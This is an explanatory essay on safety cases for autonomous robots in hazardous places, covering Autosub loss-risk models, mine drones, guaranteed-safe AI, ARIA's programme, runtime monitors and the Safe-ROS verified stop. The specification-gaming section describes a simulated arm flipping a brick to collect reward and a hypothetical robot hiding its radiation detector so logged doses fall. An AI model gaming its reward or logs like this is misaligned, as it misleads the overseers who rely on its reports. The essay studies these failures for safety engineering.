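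A new payload can have the same effect. If a sampling arm doubles the robot's mass and the brakes are no stronger, the robot's stopping distance from 0.3 m/s grows from 24 cm to 33 cm. The 300 missions without the arm do not show that the robot can stop in time with it. Some earlier results, such as tests of the radiation detector, may still hold, but the engineers must justify each one they reuse.

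Even without such changes, 300 missions may be weaker evidence than they appear. If they all used the same map, layout and starting charge, the software received nearly the same inputs each time and probably did nearly the same thing.

Collecting this evidence in the store itself would take almost six years at one mission a week, and the robot would need 30 cameras because each camera's dose budget covers ten missions. The site would therefore run most tests in a mock-up or a simulation. A mock-up without radiation would provide no evidence about how radiation affects the electronics.

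### The loss of Autosub2

The UK's National Oceanography Centre in Southampton designed and operated the Autosubs, which are uncrewed research submarines. On 16 February 2005 the centre lost Autosub2 under 250 m of ice, about 15 km from the seaward edge of the Fimbulisen ice shelf in Antarctica. The submarine was on its second mission under an ice shelf. According to *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss* (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007), only one other autonomous submarine had ever tried such a mission, and it failed to return from its first.

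*Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006) attributes the loss to a technical failure and judges an abort command and a loss of power equally likely explanations. The inquiry could not examine the wreck, but concluded that the original fault most probably dated from manufacture or assembly (52%) or from maintenance (25%). It accepted that the engineering was sound, but said the lack of formal procedures for assessing reliability and technical risk was a major management weakness.

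Whether a safety feature such as an abort command protects a submarine can depend on the mission. In open water, a submarine that aborts can rise to the surface and transmit its position. Under an ice shelf, it rises against the ice, where recovery is almost impossible.

A good record in open water would not have revealed this. *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) reports 216 missions for Autosub2. Two hundred safe returns from open water would put the loss rate there below 1.5%, but would give no upper bound on the loss rate under an ice shelf.

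### One fault in four environments

The centre wanted to send the next submarine, Autosub3, under the ice, but too few submarines had gone there for ordinary statistics, so it used expert judgement. *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* (Brito, Griffiths and Challenor, 2010) describes how eight specialists assessed 63 faults and incidents from the submarine's history and estimated the probability that each would lead to the loss of the vehicle.

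They did this separately for open water, a busy coastal bay, sea ice up to 2 m thick and an ice shelf. Griffiths and Trembanis describe a 1999 example in which a software fault left an earlier Autosub going round in an oval in the North Sea. The crew found it easily by listening for its acoustic beacon. In the example, the estimated probability of loss from this fault is 0.001 in open water, 0.003 near the coast, 0.1 under sea ice and 0.7 under an ice shelf.

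Brito and Griffiths give each specialist's average over the 63 faults. The middle column below is the mean of those eight averages.

| Environment | Mean probability that a fault leads to loss | Lowest and highest specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Open water | 2.2% | 0.2% and 7.2% |
| Coast | 2.7% | 0.3% and 9.8% |
| Sea ice | 11.3% | 1.7% and 28.2% |
| Ice shelf | 25.6% | 7.1% and 39.3% |

These are probabilities of loss once a fault has occurred, not the risk of a whole mission. The specialists disagreed widely, and the analysts built separate models for the optimists and the pessimists. But all eight rated the ice shelf as more dangerous than open water, by factors of about 5 to 150.

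To estimate the risk of a mission, the analysts also used the distance at which each fault occurred. They used a version of the Kaplan–Meier estimator from survival statistics, which multiplies the chance of survival by (1 − P/n) at each fault. P is the specialists' estimate of the probability that the fault causes a loss, and in the usual form of the estimator n is the number of missions that got at least that far. If 20 missions reached 30 km and one then had a fault with a 40% chance of causing a loss, the estimated chance of survival falls by 2% at that distance.

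### Approving missions under Pine Island Glacier

The centre used this model for an expedition to Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica in early 2009. The chief scientist listed the proposed missions, with their distances and environments. The centre's director, as the responsible owner, set an acceptable probability of losing the submarine for each set of missions. The team could go ahead only if the estimated risk was below that limit.

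In the table, fast ice is sea ice attached to the land or the glacier, and each range runs from the optimists' estimate to the pessimists'.

| Proposed missions | Acceptable risk | Estimated risk at first | Monitoring distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Three in open water and three under the shelf, 60 km each | 10% | 26–56% | 28 km |
| 2. Three under fast ice and three under both fast ice and the shelf, 120 km each | 17% | 40–81% | 33 km |
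| 3. Set 1 plus three of 120 km under the shelf | 20% | 53–86% | 43 km |
| 4. Set 2 plus three of 180 km under both | 23% | 64–96% | 48 km |

Every set was far too risky at first. The team then redesigned an actuator that had flooded on an earlier mission, and removed that mission's five faults from the model. Removing all five may have been generous, because one was a problem with the propulsion motor.

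The other change was to monitor the submarine over a set distance before sending it under the ice, so that any early faults would be more likely to appear where the crew could still recover it. In the optimists' model for the ice shelf, the chance of survival fell by about 10 percentage points in the first 30 km and by only 2 in the next 70. With the monitoring distances in the table, the estimates met the director's limits.

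The first three missions under the shelf went as planned. On the fourth, Autosub3 hit the ice 55 km in and damaged its nose, but returned to open water. Three of the centre's own specialists judged that the incident had a 58% chance of causing a loss. The submarine had also discovered a ridge about 300 m high on the seabed, and the chief scientist asked for two new missions to study it.

The team added the collision to the model and calculated a 9% risk of losing the submarine over the two new missions. The director approved them, and both succeeded.

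Six returns from under the shelf do not prove the estimates right. By the same reasoning as for the waste-store robot, they show with 95% confidence only that the chance of loss per mission was below 39% (the 3/n shortcut is too rough for such small numbers). The model's more certain benefit was making the director compare an explicit risk with an explicit limit for missions described in advance.

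### Drones in mines, and robots at the design stage

The surroundings also shaped the hazard analysis in the University of York's project *Assuring the Safety of UAVs for Mine Inspection (ASUMI)*. ASUMI identified three hazards for a drone that flies home by itself after a failure: it may hit and damage something, damage itself and perhaps crash, or start a fire or explosion. A drone that fails to complete its mission can also cause harm because someone may have to go in and recover it.

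Bringing a drone down away from people might be an acceptable last resort over farmland, but it may not be in a mine. Ryan et al. (2024) point out that a drone's lithium battery can overheat uncontrollably and ignite methane or coal dust, so even a crash in an empty part of the mine could be a significant risk. A safety case that relied on landing away from people would therefore fail underground, even for the same drone.

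The ASUMI engineers derived safety requirements from the hazards and analysed dependent failures, in which one fault causes or accompanies another. They tested a real drone in a laboratory and a simulated one in a model of a mine that included obstacles such as people. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) extends this kind of testing with a method that develops diverse test situations for a mine drone and monitors its behaviour for safety violations. This improves coverage, but someone still has to show that the simulated mine resembles the real one in ways that matter, such as dust and darkness.

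Developers can start on the safety case before they have a robot to test. At the workshop that Abeywickrama and colleagues describe, regulators and engineers wanted a safety case for inspection robots from the early stages of design, with explicit assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, and evidence in proportion to the complexity of the robot's job. They also wanted developers to show that they had considered alternative designs, as part of reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable. Their report records participants' views from one day and does not test whether early safety cases produce safer robots.

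The workshop's cases show why the assumptions need to be explicit. Engineers check the nuclear inspection robot's separate safety program with formal methods, but the mission still assumes that radiation in the room stays stable. The underwater robots that inspect a pier surface if there is a fault or the battery is low, which makes sense only because the water above is open. A drone that patrols for fires may land immediately if its battery is critically low. That is safe only if there are no people and no fire below, so the definition of the patrol area must account for both.

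### Approving one mission at a time

If evidence applies only to a particular mission, every new mission seems to need a new safety case. In *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025) complain that developers of autonomous vessels have mostly relied on case-by-case approaches within limited operational envelopes. They want a more uniform approach that is easier to audit and can serve more vessels. Writing separate safety cases for 20 similar waste stores would take a company a lot of work, much of it repetitive.

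Barker and colleagues accept that bespoke approaches remain necessary while there is no standard framework. Ships now have a common code, but it is still voluntary. Barker and colleagues propose standardising how engineers produce evidence about AI components, building on IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, and a 2024 technical report that extends that standard to AI. Software with fully specified rules can follow the existing standard, while components such as learned image recognition need additional methods. The resulting evidence goes into a safety case rather than replacing it.

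Developers can also reuse the safety argument itself. *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces* (2025) treats small drones as a family whose members differ in certain features. Engineers analyse the hazards, model the features and write one safety case with variable parts. They can then generate a version for each combination of features. The published example covers only some of the hazards and leaves out a complete risk analysis. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose reference assurance cases as templates for use across industries.

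Templates reduce writing and help engineers remember standard hazards, but using the same template at two sites doesn't make test results from one valid at the other. If two waste stores have the same type of floor, lighting and containers, the company can argue that the robot's 300 missions in one are good evidence for the other. If the second store has a damp aisle, the company can reuse most of the argument but needs new braking tests.

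Case-by-case approval also does not have to be slow. The Autosub team assessed two new missions during the expedition, after a collision, because it already had a model that it could update with new distances and faults. Building that model had required years of fault records and a long consultation with specialists. A company that keeps similar records, and notes the conditions in which each result was obtained, could reassess a changed mission much faster than one that has only a list of successful runs.

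## Why behaviour in open environments is hard to bound

A company can reassess a changed mission quickly if it knows what has changed, but it may not know in an open environment, where nobody can list in advance every situation the robot may meet. The safety case depends on that list, yet operators want autonomy most in these environments. For example, debris across the planned route makes autonomy useful but also makes the list harder to complete.

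### Scenarios that nobody has identified

SACE (Hawkins et al.) illustrates the problem with a diagram of overlapping regions. The largest contains every possible real-world scenario, and a smaller one inside it contains the known scenarios. The boundary of the operational domain model (ODM) encloses some known scenarios and some unknown ones.

Developers have analysed the hazards of the identified scenarios inside the ODM and written requirements and tests for them. The greatest concern is an unidentified scenario inside the ODM, because the safety claim covers it but no analysis or mitigation supports the claim for that scenario.

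Suppose a contractor leaves a sheet of clear plastic hanging across an aisle in the waste store. The floor is dry, the lights are on, the dose rate is normal and nobody is present, so the robot is within every limit of its operating envelope. Its laser scanner may still fail to detect the sheet.

Developers want as few unidentified scenarios as possible, but they can't count them directly. They can get a partial measure from the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the number of kinds of situation that have occurred exactly once. If the logs of 300 missions contain 12 such kinds, the chance that the next mission brings a new kind is about 12 ÷ 300, or 4%. The estimate measures how often new kinds of situation occur but not how severe they are, and it assumes that future missions resemble past ones.

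### Counting the combinations

Even developers who know every relevant condition can't examine every combination. If an ODM has 20 conditions with four possible values each, there are 4²⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. A simulator running a thousand tests a second would need about 35 years to cover them all.

Software testers often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values occurs together in at least one test. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, so the tests must cover 3,040 combinations. Each test covers 190 of them, so testers need at least 16 tests, and a few dozen are usually enough.

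A fault may appear only when three conditions occur together. Suppose the waste-store robot drives at 0.3 m/s and takes half a second to react. Worn brakes halve its braking force, a sampling arm doubles its mass, and dust cuts its sensor range from several metres to 40 cm.

| Conditions | Stopping distance | Sensor range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn brakes and dust | 33 cm | 40 cm | Stops in time |
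| Sampling arm and dust | 33 cm | 40 cm | Stops in time |
| Worn brakes and sampling arm | 51 cm | Several metres | Stops in time |
| All three | 51 cm | 40 cm | May hit the obstacle |

A pairwise test set would include the last row only by chance. The 20 conditions produce 72,960 triples of values, and 40 tests can cover at most 45,600 of them, leaving at least 37% untested.

Pairwise coverage also ignores order, although dust that appears before the robot enters an aisle is a different problem from dust that appears when the robot is halfway along it. If testers reduce lighting to four levels, they may miss a fault that occurs only between two of them. And if the plastic sheet isn't on the list of conditions, no combination of those conditions will include it.

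Engineers can calculate some behaviour without checking each combination of conditions separately. The formula for stopping distance, for example, covers every combination of speed, mass and braking force. The number of combinations matters most for behaviour that nobody can calculate, such as how image-recognition software will label a dusty scene.

### The gap between intention and specification

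*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification requires. It traces the gap to three causes: the system's surroundings are complex and unpredictable, the system itself is also complex and unpredictable, and the system takes over decisions that people used to make.

The third cause is easy to overlook because people make many of these decisions without a written rule. A driver may cross a solid line to get round an obstacle, and other drivers may expect this. A car that never crossed the line might stop unexpectedly, and the car behind could run into it. In the waste store, the rule against coming within 1 m of a container presumably protects the containers. If debris leaves only a 90 cm gap on the way out, a person would probably edge past slowly, but a robot that obeys the rule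 has to stay and absorb radiation.

Burton and colleagues also discuss AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure for intensive-care patients with sepsis. The doctors intend to cure the patient, which the program represents as a preference for actions likely to move the patient into a higher-scoring state. There are 750 possible states, based on 48 recorded variables. The program ignores the patient's history and anything missing from the electronic record, so it may recommend more fluid even when a doctor can see that the patient already has too much.

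A system can be unsafe even if its specification perfectly matches what its developers intended. Khlaaf criticises AI developers for judging safety by whether a system does what was intended, because safety engineers must also consider harm that results from the intent itself. For example, a robot could make exactly the daily tour its owners intended and still spread contaminated dust along its route.

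### Recognising a person

Some tasks have no complete specification. A mission definition can require the robot to stop if it detects a person, but the software needs a rule for deciding whether an image contains a person. Nobody can write a rule that covers someone crouching, someone in a white protective suit against a white wall, and someone hidden behind a drum except for a boot, so developers train a neural network on labelled images, which take the place of a specification.

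Burton and colleagues point out that developers who use machine learning no longer have to write down the intended behaviour, but they must show that the learned behaviour matches it. In their illustration, a network gives an 83% probability that part of a video frame shows a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives a 26% probability for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign.

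Developers can reduce this flicker by making the robot stop if the network detected a person in any of the last ten frames. If the network missed the person in 20% of frames, independently each time, it would miss them in all ten about once in ten million times. But errors in successive frames are rarely independent. If the network can't distinguish a white suit from a white wall, it may miss the person in all ten frames for the same reason.

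Testing can reveal such a weakness but can't rule out others. Even a vast number of test cases can't prove that learned software meets a requirement for every possible input (McCloskey, Allsopp and Carter, 2019, *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that Use Machine Learning*).

### Surroundings that respond to the robot

An environment can also change after testing, sometimes because the robot is there. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. The paper infers that the car's failure rate is probably below one per million miles. (With 95% confidence, the bound is about three per million.) But once people are used to automated cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the estimate might then no longer hold.

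The same thing could happen in the waste store. After 300 missions without trouble, workers may start leaving equipment in the aisles because they expect the robot to go round it. The robot's good record would then have helped to create conditions that the record doesn't cover.

### Meeting the objective and missing its purpose

A reinforcement learning controller tries actions and learns to prefer those that earn a higher score, or reward. It may find a way to earn the reward without doing what its designers wanted, which researchers call specification gaming. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the gap between specified and intended goals one of the main reasons for concern about advanced AI, and cite a 2020 collection of examples by Krakovna and others.

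In one robotics example from that collection, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to place a red Lego brick on top of a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside when the arm was not touching it. Instead of stacking the bricks, the arm turned the red one upside down, which raised its underside and earned the reward.

Anyone watching could see that the arm had failed, but in a hazardous environment there may be nobody watching, and the logs may look good. Suppose a learned controller for the waste-store robot is penalised for the radiation dose its detector records. It could learn to turn so that the battery shields the detector. The recorded dose would fall, but the camera would absorb as much radiation as before and wear out sooner than the maintenance team expected.

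Controllers can also behave this way without learning. The maze robot that parked in another robot's corner, so that its own obligations no longer applied, had a controller synthesised from a formula. Learned controllers add another difficulty, because they can acquire the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. If the entrance was always the brightest place in the training mock-ups, a robot that appears to have learned to return there may only have learned to drive towards light.

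### Making the environment less open

Operators can restrict the environment or alter it. Burton and colleagues describe motorway systems that work only on certain stretches of road, in a limited range of weather and without overtaking. City vehicles stay in areas with detailed maps, and traffic lights can transmit their state so a car doesn't depend entirely on its cameras. In the waste store, the operators could lock the door, install fixed lamps and keep the floor dry. If these measures fixed 14 of the 20 conditions, 4,096 combinations would remain, and all of them could be run in a simulator.

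Restricting the environment works well where it is possible, but it reduces what the system can do. It may also be impossible where autonomy is most useful. Nobody can clear the debris from a damaged reactor or a collapsed mine tunnel beforehand without sending in the people the robot was meant to replace. A restriction must also apply to the environment itself, not only to the data the system uses. AI Clinician has a simpler problem to solve because it uses only recorded numbers, but unrecorded fluid loss still affects the patient.

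Burton and colleagues expect developers to relax restrictions gradually as they collect evidence. Each relaxation exposes the system to new scenarios, so developers have to update the specification after the system enters service.

### Specifying only part of the behaviour

As part of a Dstl-funded project led by the consultancy Frazer-Nash, McCloskey and colleagues suggest partial specifications for systems whose full range of scenarios nobody can identify. Engineers write down properties that must hold in every scenario, without listing the scenarios. For example, the rule that a robot must never enter a marked zone applies whether the obstacle ahead is a pipe, a bucket or something nobody anticipated.

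Partial specifications can help with perception too. Developers can't completely define what counts as a person, but they can require that the network's output not change sharply between two nearly identical frames. The drop from 83% to 26% violates that requirement, and a tester can detect it without deciding what the frames show.

Such rules are necessary but far from sufficient. A network that always outputs "no person" is perfectly stable, but it misses every person. A partial specification therefore supports a claim about particular failures, and the safety case needs other evidence for the other failures.

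### Checking assumptions and preparing for surprises

Developers can state the assumptions behind a safety claim and have a runtime monitor check them. If one assumption is that the dose rate will not exceed 15 Gy per hour, the robot can measure the dose rate and respond when it approaches that limit. The monitor can detect some changes that developers didn't foresee, because it can register a rise in radiation without identifying the cause.

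However, the monitor can check only what it can measure, and the plastic sheet leaves every measured condition within its limits. A monitor that compared the robot's movement with its wheel rotation would detect a problem, but only after the robot had driven into the sheet.

For this reason, Hawkins and colleagues treat resilience, the ability to adapt safely to events nobody planned for, as an important requirement. Moving at 0.3 m/s with limited force, the waste-store robot might push gently against the sheet, detect the resistance and back away. Its designers would have needed to foresee only that the robot might touch something it couldn't see, not that the object would be a plastic sheet.

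Resilience is also hard to demonstrate. Once testers choose a surprise, it becomes an identified scenario, so success in 20 such tests is only indirect evidence of how the robot will handle the next surprise. The evidence is stronger when independent testers choose the tests and keep them secret from the developers. A robot may still meet a situation in which every available action is dangerous.

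### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In May 2024, Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a more ambitious approach. A "guaranteed safe" AI system has three components besides the AI itself:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
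- A **verifier** provides a guarantee, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the waste-store robot, the world model would cover its movement, its brakes and the radiation. The specification might limit the chance of touching a container to one in 10,000 per mission. The guarantee could be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of such a bound that improves with more computation.

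Some researchers argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss serious failures. They point to civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theoretical understanding later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The example shows how valuable a theory can be, but bridge engineers had to model loads and materials, which are much easier to describe than everything that may happen in a street.

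Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

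Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. In his view, the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody now has to show that the world model is accurate enough. He would prefer researchers to spend that time working out directly what could go wrong.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replied in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can be a "sound overapproximation", which allows for everything that can really happen and perhaps more. For example, a model that gives a temperature only as "below 50 degrees" can be accurate without being precise.

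The waste-store robot shows both the strength and the drawback of this reply. Suppose engineers assume only that the robot can brake at 0.25 m/s² or better. They can then prove that it stops within 33 cm from 0.3 m/s, without knowing the floor's exact condition. If an oil patch reduces braking to 0.05 m/s², the assumption is false and the proof no longer applies. The engineers could include oil in the model, but the guaranteed stopping distance would then grow to 1.05 m. Driving at 0.1 m/s would reduce it to 15 cm but triple the radiation dose on the way.

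An overapproximation can become so cautious that it rules out useful work. For example, an engineer could model a person as an object that may move in any direction at up to 2 m/s. This model would be adequate for a nearly empty store, but a robot in a crowded corridor might never be able to prove that it was safe to move. One commenter on Ammann's reply, who had attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted, called the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible". The same commenter argued that anyone who really had a guarantee would not need to monitor the system while it ran. This second objection is weaker, because a guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and monitoring can reveal when it is not.

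Narrower guarantees look more achievable. For the pipe-following underwater vehicle, Farrell and colleagues report the use of online reachability, which recalculates during the mission where the vehicle could end up, given the current uncertainty about its surroundings. In another comment on Ammann's post, a co-author of the 2024 proposal defends its example of a machine that would make only DNA sequences on a list approved by a safety board. The proof would show that the machine keeps to the list, but biologists would still have to decide which sequences are harmless. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much proving such limited properties would reduce the danger from AI.

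### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the programme's budget as £59 million. Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. A "gatekeeper" would check the AI's outputs before they took effect.

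The programme changed course in November 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so there was less reason to pay a team to develop specialised ones. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and expanded the planned software tools beyond controlling physical systems to areas such as software and hardware verification.

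Ammann now directs the programme, and her *Safeguarded AI* (2026) sets out the revised plan. ARIA has moved £18 million from the cancelled work to the tools. Ammann thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The first applications are in cybersecurity. Energy, transport and other physical systems may follow as the tools improve. "Robotics in human environments" appears only in an appendix of possible uses.

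ARIA and Ammann attribute the change to the pace of AI progress and the urgency of protecting software from attack, and neither presents it as a concession to the critics. But the world model is also easier to write for cybersecurity, because much of a program's environment consists of other programs. HACMS, an earlier US military research programme, put formally verified software on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, and the software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. This is strong evidence that the software can resist hackers, but it doesn't show whether a helicopter can avoid physical hazards such as power lines.

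AI may soon make proofs much easier to produce, which would help with the number of combinations but not with choosing the right specification. Ammann expects that trust will then depend more on the specifications and assumptions that people have to check. ARIA's programme therefore also funds ways of showing reviewers counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

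## Enforcing limits while the robot works

To keep the waste-store robot out of the marked zone, the site needs something that acts on the robot as it moves. This can be a fence, software that blocks certain commands, or a second controller that takes over from the first. A proof about the robot's software is not enough, because the robot could still enter the zone if a wheel slips or its position estimate is wrong.

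### Physical and software barriers

A fence works whatever the robot's software does. The 2021 white paper *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* advises developers who add autonomy to a robot to start with the physical barriers already in place, as a last line of defence if other safety systems fail. But a fence acts only on contact, and a robot that drives into it may get stuck. Somebody then has to free it, possibly in a room that people should not enter.

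For this reason the white paper also suggests logical barriers. Software tracks the robot's position and stops it from moving forward once it enters a buffer zone in front of the fence. The robot normally stops before reaching the fence and can still drive away by itself. The same software can guard an area with no fence, such as the marked zone, though nothing then stops the robot if the software fails.

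A logical barrier is in the wrong place if the robot's position estimate is wrong, while a fence may be too weak to stop a heavier robot. A site that uses both is protected unless both fail at the same time.

### How wide the buffer must be

To validate a logical barrier, the white paper suggests analysing the robot's reaction and braking time at its maximum speed. The buffer has to cover three distances:

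- **Reaction:** the robot keeps moving at speed v for the reaction time t, so it covers v × t.
- **Braking:** at a constant deceleration a, the robot needs v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a).
- **Position error:** the robot may be closer to the barrier than it calculates, by up to e.

The buffer distance is therefore:

d = v × t + v²/(2a) + e

A robot that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.3 seconds, brakes at 1 m/s² and locates itself to within 0.1 m needs a margin of 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.9 m. The next table changes one of these figures at a time.

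| Change | Buffer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 m |
| Position error of 0.3 m | 1.1 m |
| Reaction time of 0.6 s | 1.2 m |
| Braking at 0.5 m/s² | 1.4 m |
| Speed of 2 m/s | 2.7 m |

Speed has the largest effect because the braking distance grows with its square. The reaction time must include everything between the event and the first effect of the brakes: the wait for the next sensor reading, the calculation, the message to the motors and the delay in the brakes. Each figure should be the worst the operating envelope allows, since a buffer based on averages would be too short about half the time.

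The formula also assumes that the barrier doesn't move. A person walking towards the robot at 1 m/s covers 1.3 m in the 1.3 seconds the robot takes to stop, so the buffer must grow to 2.2 m.

With the figures used earlier for the waste-store robot (a speed of 0.3 m/s, a half-second delay before braking, a deceleration of 0.5 m/s² and a position error of 5 cm), the buffer is 29 cm. To stay 1 m away from a container ahead, the robot must start braking when its estimated distance is 1.29 m. On a damp floor that halves the deceleration, it must start at 1.38 m.

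These figures can change during the robot's working life. The white paper recommends that robots monitor their own hardware for signs of wear. The waste-store robot could measure its deceleration every time it stops, and travel more slowly or widen its buffer if the brakes no longer reach 0.5 m/s².

### Monitors that report and monitors that intervene

A logical barrier is one kind of runtime monitor. When a monitor detects that the robot has violated its specification, it can log the failure, alert a responsible person or put the robot into a safe state. The white paper calls this last response runtime enforcement, which can include holding the robot to a speed or force limit even when a human operator tries to exceed it.

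Reporting a problem is enough when a delay does little harm. If the waste store's layout no longer matches the robot's map, the robot can try to update the map or alert someone. But an alert is useless if the robot is about to enter the marked zone and the walls are blocking its radio signal.

Monitors that check limits without enforcing them are also useful during development. Farrell and colleagues describe one in a simulated warehouse, where a robot hangs from a ceiling gantry and a human operator works below. The monitor checked the distance between them against limits derived from standards for robots that work alongside people. Developers can use such a monitor to find out how often a robot breaks a rule before deciding what it should do instead.

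To prevent violations, predictive monitors use a formal model of the system to work out in advance whether it will break a rule. The buffer is a very simple version of this, because it marks the last point at which braking still keeps the robot out.

The white paper recommends that a monitor be simpler and easier to analyse than the component it checks, and suggests running it on separate hardware so that one fault cannot disable both. It also says that a learned image classifier should not control the motors directly, and that a more analysable "governor" should check its output first. Suppose the waste-store robot's neural network labels a grey drum as empty floor. A governor that compares this label with the laser scanner's distance readings can block the command to drive on. The governor would not catch the sheet of clear plastic, because the scanner misses it too.

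False alarms from the monitor interrupt the mission. A scanner that takes 10 readings a second makes 72,000 checks in a two-hour mission. If one in 10,000 falsely shows an obstacle, the robot stops unnecessarily about seven times. Requiring three such readings in a row before the robot stops would prevent most of these false stops, unless something like a cloud of dust affects several readings together. It would also add 0.2 seconds to the reaction time, so a robot moving at 0.3 m/s would need a buffer 6 cm larger.

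Monitors can also check the robot's surroundings. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes a monitor for a car that parks itself after the driver gets out. The car measures conditions such as light, rain, fog and its own speed. A Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of events depend on one another, then estimates how likely the car's obstacle detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is. If that likelihood is low, the car could slow down before the detector misses anything.

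Such a monitor needs exact limits for every condition. The two researchers define heavy rain as 0.77 cm per hour or more and the worst class of fog as visibility below 60 m. They refine the limits with rules that a program learns from simulations. At least two of these rules conflict. For the same light, visibility and sun angle, one rule excludes any speed above about 44 km/h, while another permits 60 km/h in dry weather. Someone has to find and resolve such conflicts before a monitor enforces the rules.

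### A simple controller that takes over

Stopping is the easiest intervention, but some limits require more than that. If the battery runs low at the far end of the waste store, the robot has to drive back. Engineers can give it two controllers. A complex one runs the mission and may include learned components that nobody can fully verify. The other is simple and can do very little, but engineers have verified that it is safe. A switch monitors the robot and hands control to the simple controller when necessary. This arrangement is called Simplex, and the broader approach is called runtime assurance.

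The switch has to act while the simple controller can still succeed. Suppose the simple controller retraces the robot's recorded path, which uses 0.5% of the battery per metre. At 40 m from the entrance, the return takes 20% of the battery, or 24% with a margin of one fifth. If the switch checks the charge only once per metre, a threshold of 24% is too low, because by the next check the robot will have used another 0.5% and will need 24.6% to return from 41 m. So at 40 m the switch must act if the charge is below 25.1%.

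Engineers also have to decide when the complex controller may resume. If the simple controller stops the robot 29 cm from an obstacle and hands back control at 30 cm, the robot may repeatedly start and stop. Handing back control at a greater distance, such as 40 cm, prevents this.

Simplex is attractive because its safety argument does not depend on the complex controller. Developers can replace that controller's planner with a learned one, or with one based on a language model, without repeating the proofs about the simple controller and the switch. But those proofs rely on assumptions. For example, a simple controller that retraces the robot's path works only if the path is still clear, and debris may have fallen across it since the robot passed. The switch also protects only against dangers that its designers equipped it to detect.

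### Safe-ROS: a verified stop for an inspection robot

*Safe-ROS*, which a team at the University of Manchester published in November 2025, applies a similar arrangement to nuclear inspection. The robot is a Scout Mini, a small commercial vehicle with four driven wheels and a laser scanner. Its navigation software comes from ROS, a widely used collection of robot software, and uses probabilistic methods that can cause unsafe movements when sensor readings are noisy or the position estimate is wrong. The team added a separate safety system to oversee this software rather than trying to verify it.

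The safety system enforces one requirement: when the robot detects an obstacle within 5 cm, it must stop immediately. It has two parts:

- **The agent** is a small program with explicit beliefs and a single plan. When it receives the belief that the robot is too close to an obstacle, it sends a stop signal and records the belief that the robot has stopped.
- **The interceptor** sits between the navigation software and the motors. It normally passes on every speed command unchanged, but after a stop signal it replaces each command with zero.

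The team wrote the requirement in FRET's restricted English, which produced this formula:

G(too_close → F stopped)

Whenever the robot is too close to something, it is stopped at that moment or later. A model checker explored all possible runs of the agent program and confirmed that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. The team then modelled the interceptor in Dafny, whose prover confirmed that the model outputs only zero speed while a stop request is in force and otherwise passes on the original command.

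The tests used a mission much like the waste-store robot's, with three inspection points and a return to the start. In a simulated waste store, the navigation software often drove so close to walls and objects that the agent stopped the robot. The team adjusted the navigation settings to keep planned paths out of unsafe areas, but the safety system still intervened several times. In the laboratory, the researchers placed cones and barrels in the robot's way, moved some from their mapped positions before a run, and moved others while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected something within the threshold.

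The repeated interventions are good evidence that the navigation software needed supervision. The laboratory tests show that the stop signal reached the motors of a real robot, which neither proof could show. *Safe-ROS* does not report how many tests were run or how far from the obstacle the robot stopped, so the tests provide no bound on the failure rate.

### What the Safe-ROS proofs cover

The requirement is to stop "immediately", but the formula specifies only "eventually", because the model checker can't handle explicit time limits. The proof therefore doesn't establish a deadline for stopping. The team acknowledges this and suggests checking the timing with another method.

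The property also describes what the agent believes. The agent records that the robot has stopped as soon as it sends the signal, without measuring whether the wheels are still turning. If the brakes failed, the formula would remain true while the robot hit the wall. The proof does not cover sensor errors or delayed messages either.

The team's published code for the model checker's environment supplies the belief "stopped" at random, but it does not show where the belief "too close" comes from. If the model checker never supplied that belief, the formula would be true only because its "if" part was always false.

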